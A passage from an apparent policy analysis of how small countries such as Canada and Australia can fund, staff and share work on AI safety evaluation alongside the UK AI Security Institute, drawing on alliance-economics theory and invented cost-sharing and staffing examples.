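The British budget is the least certain of these figures because it comes from a blog, RCN Australia (2025). Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report for the news agency AAP, gives $120 million a year, which is close to £66 million if those are Australian dollars. The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million. UK AISI counts more than 100 technical staff alone, so The Star's May 2026 figure of "roughly 100 employees" may leave out the other teams.

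The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives Canada's figure as an initial budget. CIFAR runs part of the institute's research, so the money pays for university research as well as government testers (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). Australia's institute will also receive continuing funds from 2029–30, according to a budget table in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*.

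If both governments spread the money evenly across years, Canada spends CA$10 million a year (about £5.5 million) and Australia about A$7.5 million (under £4 million). That is about 13 pence per resident in each country, compared with nearly £1 in Britain.

Australian politicians have argued about whether this is enough. In a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the institute had so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that it was one element of a wider AI plan and would grow stronger over time, Dudley-Nicholson reported. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the independent MP Kate Chaney called for up to A$100 million a year, partly because she expects AI safety to become a large industry. In a January 2026 survey of 139 AI safety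 professionals, 77 per cent recommended at least A$25 million a year, according to the website Failure First. The respondents would benefit from a larger budget, but per resident, A$25 million would still be only about half of what Britain spends.

### Why the larger partner pays more

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Olson and Zeckhauser asked why the large members of NATO spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the small ones. They called deterrence a collective good because it protects every ally, whoever pays for it. A good is collective if nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting, or if one more member can use it at little or no extra cost.

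Each government compares the cost of a little more defence with the benefit to its own country, and ignores the benefit to its allies. A large country has more to protect, so it keeps spending after a small one has stopped. The alliance as a whole also buys too little, because each member stops when the cost of more defence exceeds its own benefit, even if the members' combined benefit would still exceed the cost.

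Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated this with two invented countries. Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would have bought alone. That gives Little Atlantis more than it would have bought for itself, so it pays nothing. The real split was less extreme. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Portugal was a clear exception. It had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7 per cent while fighting an independence movement in Angola.

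Portugal's army served a national purpose and strengthened NATO as a by-product. Economists later included such private benefits in a "joint product model", which Sandler (1993) describes in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*. In this model, the more a country gains for itself, the less it waits for others to pay. The model fits UK AISI well. The institute's findings help other countries, but Britain alone gets its daily advice to ministers and much of the influence that comes with expertise. The gap between £1 and 13 pence per resident is what we would expect from the model, though three countries are too few to test it.

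Olson and Zeckhauser recommended changing members' incentives. They saw no point in telling small members that they ought to pay more, since those members were following their own interests. If the members agree in advance what percentage of the cost of any addition each will pay, and each percentage matches that member's share of the benefits, they will all want the same total amount.

NATO members paid agreed percentages of the cost of shared depots and pipelines. Relative to its income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. The percentages only partly explain this, because the small members on the European continent also earned money from the construction and ended up owning the facilities. Countries don't always pay their agreed shares, and at the United Nations the smaller countries were more likely to fall behind.

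### A test suite that nobody builds alone

An invented example shows when a group can leave the work to its largest member. One large country and four small ones want two test suites. The general suite measures dangerous abilities in English, and the language suite checks whether safeguards hold in the small countries' languages.

| | General suite | Language suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 6 |
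| Value to the large partner | 12 | 1 |
| Value to each small partner | 3 | 4 |
| Total value | 24 | 17 |

The large partner builds the general suite because it gains 12 − 10 = 2 even if nobody helps. Each small partner then gets something worth 3 for free, so it has no reason to offer money. The large partner can hardly threaten to stop, since it would lose its own gain of 2.

No country builds the language suite on its own, because it costs 6 and no country gains more than 4 from it. Yet it is worth 4 to each of the four small partners and 1 to the large partner, or 17 in total. If the small partners pay 1.5 each, each has a net gain of 2.5, the large partner gains 1 without paying, and the group is better off by 11.

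The four still have a reason to cheat, as the next table shows.

| Small partners that pay | Each pays | Each payer gains | Each non-payer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

A country that refuses to pay gains 4 instead of 2.5 if the other three go ahead without it, which they might, since each would still gain 2. But if three of the four refuse, the partners won't get the suite. They can agree not to start until all four have paid, though a country that expects the others to go ahead anyway may still refuse.

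Because evaluators have to keep many of the questions secret anyway, the countries that pay for a test suite can also withhold it from a country that did not pay. Military allies usually lack this option. That country would still learn from any scores the others published, but it could not run the suite on the chatbot that its own hospitals use.

The partners should also agree how to split the cost of later additions. Suppose a new set of fraud tasks costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each of the four small partners. None would buy it alone, but all four would want it at 0.25 each. Upkeep also costs money, and without it people will soon stop trusting the suite. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes running a public collection of AI tests to which many people contribute. Someone has to organise the contributors, check that others can reproduce the results and decide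 how often to repeat each test.

Countries can also contribute work. In the Network's joint tests, most members provided translation and grading rather than money. This suits a country with little cash, and its staff learn from the work, which gives the country its own reason to contribute. But partners may disagree about what a week of grading is worth, while a cash contribution, such as Canada's CA$1 million for the Alignment Project, is easier to count.

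### Three plans for ten specialists

A country with ten specialists who each work 220 days a year has 2,200 working days in all. If it has four international agreements and each takes one specialist one day a week, it spends about 180 of those days, or 8 per cent, on meetings, drafts and calls. An institute with 100 specialists would spend less than 1 per cent of its working days on the same four agreements.

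About 2,000 days remain. Suppose that a thorough evaluation of a new model takes 400.

| Plan | Result after a year | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat British tests | Five models tested a second time | An independent check, and experienced staff | Mostly the same answers, and only for models the country can get |
| Specialise | A new test suite, used on several models | Results that nobody else has | Little knowledge of other risks |
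| Rely on published findings | Advice on many models, with most of the staff free for other work | Low cost | No way to notice a wrong result, and no answer to questions nobody else has asked |

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle to repeating standard benchmark tests than one might expect. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, took 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. But another project found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, mainly because of the software that connected the model to its tools. A small country could not afford to repeat the tests in which UK AISI ran agents for millions of steps to see what more computing power achieves.

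The work required also depends on the type of test. A computer can grade multiple-choice questions, so one specialist can repeat a large set with little effort. NAAIMES (2026) points out that open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, and evaluators often need a rubric (a written grading guide) to judge them. For a language with few speakers, the person who writes the rubric and checks the grades will usually have to come from the partner country.

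The French institute, INESIA, addressed the choice in July 2026 in *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should start with the decision that the test will inform, asking who will make it and which results would change what that person does next. They should then run a light test for signs of a problem, and go deeper only if they find any. Their report should make the limits of the work clear.

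One way to save money is to draw on existing bodies, as France did with INESIA. It brings together four of them, including the cyber security agency ANSSI and the measurement laboratory LNE, which had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems (LNE, 2025). A small country could likewise borrow people from its cyber agency, universities and standards body before it hires anyone.

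For example, suppose a health ministry wants to buy a chatbot for patients, but will reject it if more than 5 per cent of its answers are dangerous. Testers ask it 40 realistic questions in the national language. If ten answers are dangerous, the true rate is almost certainly above 5 per cent, and the ministry can reject the product after a few days' work. If none is dangerous, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent, so the testers continue. They would need 59 questions in total without a dangerous answer to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent.

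Suppose the same testers consider repeating a British test of whether a new model can break into a simulated network, and the result would be used to decide whether hospitals should install security updates faster. The British result is enough to decide that, and a second test would not change the decision unless there were reason to doubt the first.

A country that starts with a forty-question test will seldom find a rare failure, or an ability that appears only after weeks of capability elicitation. For dangers such as help with biological weapons, a quick test that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model is safe, so a country with ten specialists does better to rely on an institute that can search for months.

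The three plans therefore suit different decisions, and the country can combine them. It might put six people on a specialism, two on checking samples of other institutes' results, and two on reading published findings and advising ministers. The specialism should be work that national decisions depend on and larger institutes are unlikely to do. Singapore's work on whole applications meets both conditions, and so would most tests in a small language. A country that contributes something else, as Norway could with electricity and Ukraine does with data, can manage with fewer testers, but it still needs a few who understand what it receives in return.

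### What can go wrong

A country that gives up its own general testing depends on Britain, and could be left without test results if Britain loses access to new models again or stops sharing. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies had the better bargaining position, because a large ally hurts itself when it withdraws protection. That argument is weaker here, because Britain would lose little by sending one small country fewer reports. Specialising in work that Britain wants would give the country something to bargain with.

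A second partner helps only if its information comes from a different source. Canada and Singapore can't replace British findings on an unreleased model that neither has seen. A direct agreement with a developer, like Australia's with Anthropic, is a better backup, and so is being able to test released models through an ordinary customer account. That is a good reason to keep two people practised in testing.

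*Loss of staff.* UK AISI recruits from the same small pool of people as its smaller partners. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, with a deadline in August 2026, described it as the "world's largest and best-funded team" for understanding the risks of advanced AI, with direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. A ten-person institute can't compete with that, and it may lose its specialism if the two people who built its language suite leave. Closer cooperation makes such departures more likely, because staff exchanges introduce a country's best testers to a larger employer.

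There seem to be no public figures on how many testers have moved between institutes. Avoiding Britain would do little to stop a country losing testers, because AI companies would still be hiring. A better safeguard is to require secondees to return under the exchange agreement and to have at least two people learn each task. A six-month secondment takes up 5 per cent of a ten-person team's yearly capacity, so the country could ask Britain to send someone in return for the same period.

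*Duplicated work.* It can be worth having two institutes run the same test on the same model, because the Network's 2024 pilot showed how easily a single institute can get a wrong score without noticing. The value of the second test depends on how much it differs from the first. Suppose each institute has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If the second institute copies the first one's software and prompts, it will probably make the same mistakes, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent.

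Shared tools such as Inspect make testing cheaper and results easier to compare, but an error in the tool affects everyone who uses it. A small institute can get much of the benefit of replication by repeating a sample of the tasks with its own prompts. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks make 200 runs, which would cost less than $400 in computing at the Leaderboard's average price. The specialists' time would cost far more, so the institute should save these checks for results that a minister is about to act on.

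*Findings may arrive too late or with too much removed.* A British report may appear weeks after a model goes on sale, when a partner's companies have already adopted it. The report can still be useful for cyber security, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. A report that arrives two months after release leaves two to five months to prepare for attackers who use open-weight models, but it comes too late to prepare for those who already have access to the closed model.

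Missing details are mainly a problem for other testers. A cyber agency deciding how quickly hospitals should update their software needs to know what kinds of weakness the model can exploit and how reliably, but it doesn't need the working attack. The French advice is useful to the recipient too. A partner that tells UK AISI in advance what it has to decide, and by when, is more likely to get a short, usable answer than one that waits for the full report.

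An institute that wants to check the British result, or try the same questions on another model, needs information the published report leaves out. The Canadian proposal for selective disclosure would give trusted institutes more information than the public gets, but only if the developer's terms and security rules allow it. If they don't, UK AISI could still run the secret questions on the partner's model and send back only the score, but the partner would have to trust the method without being able to check it.
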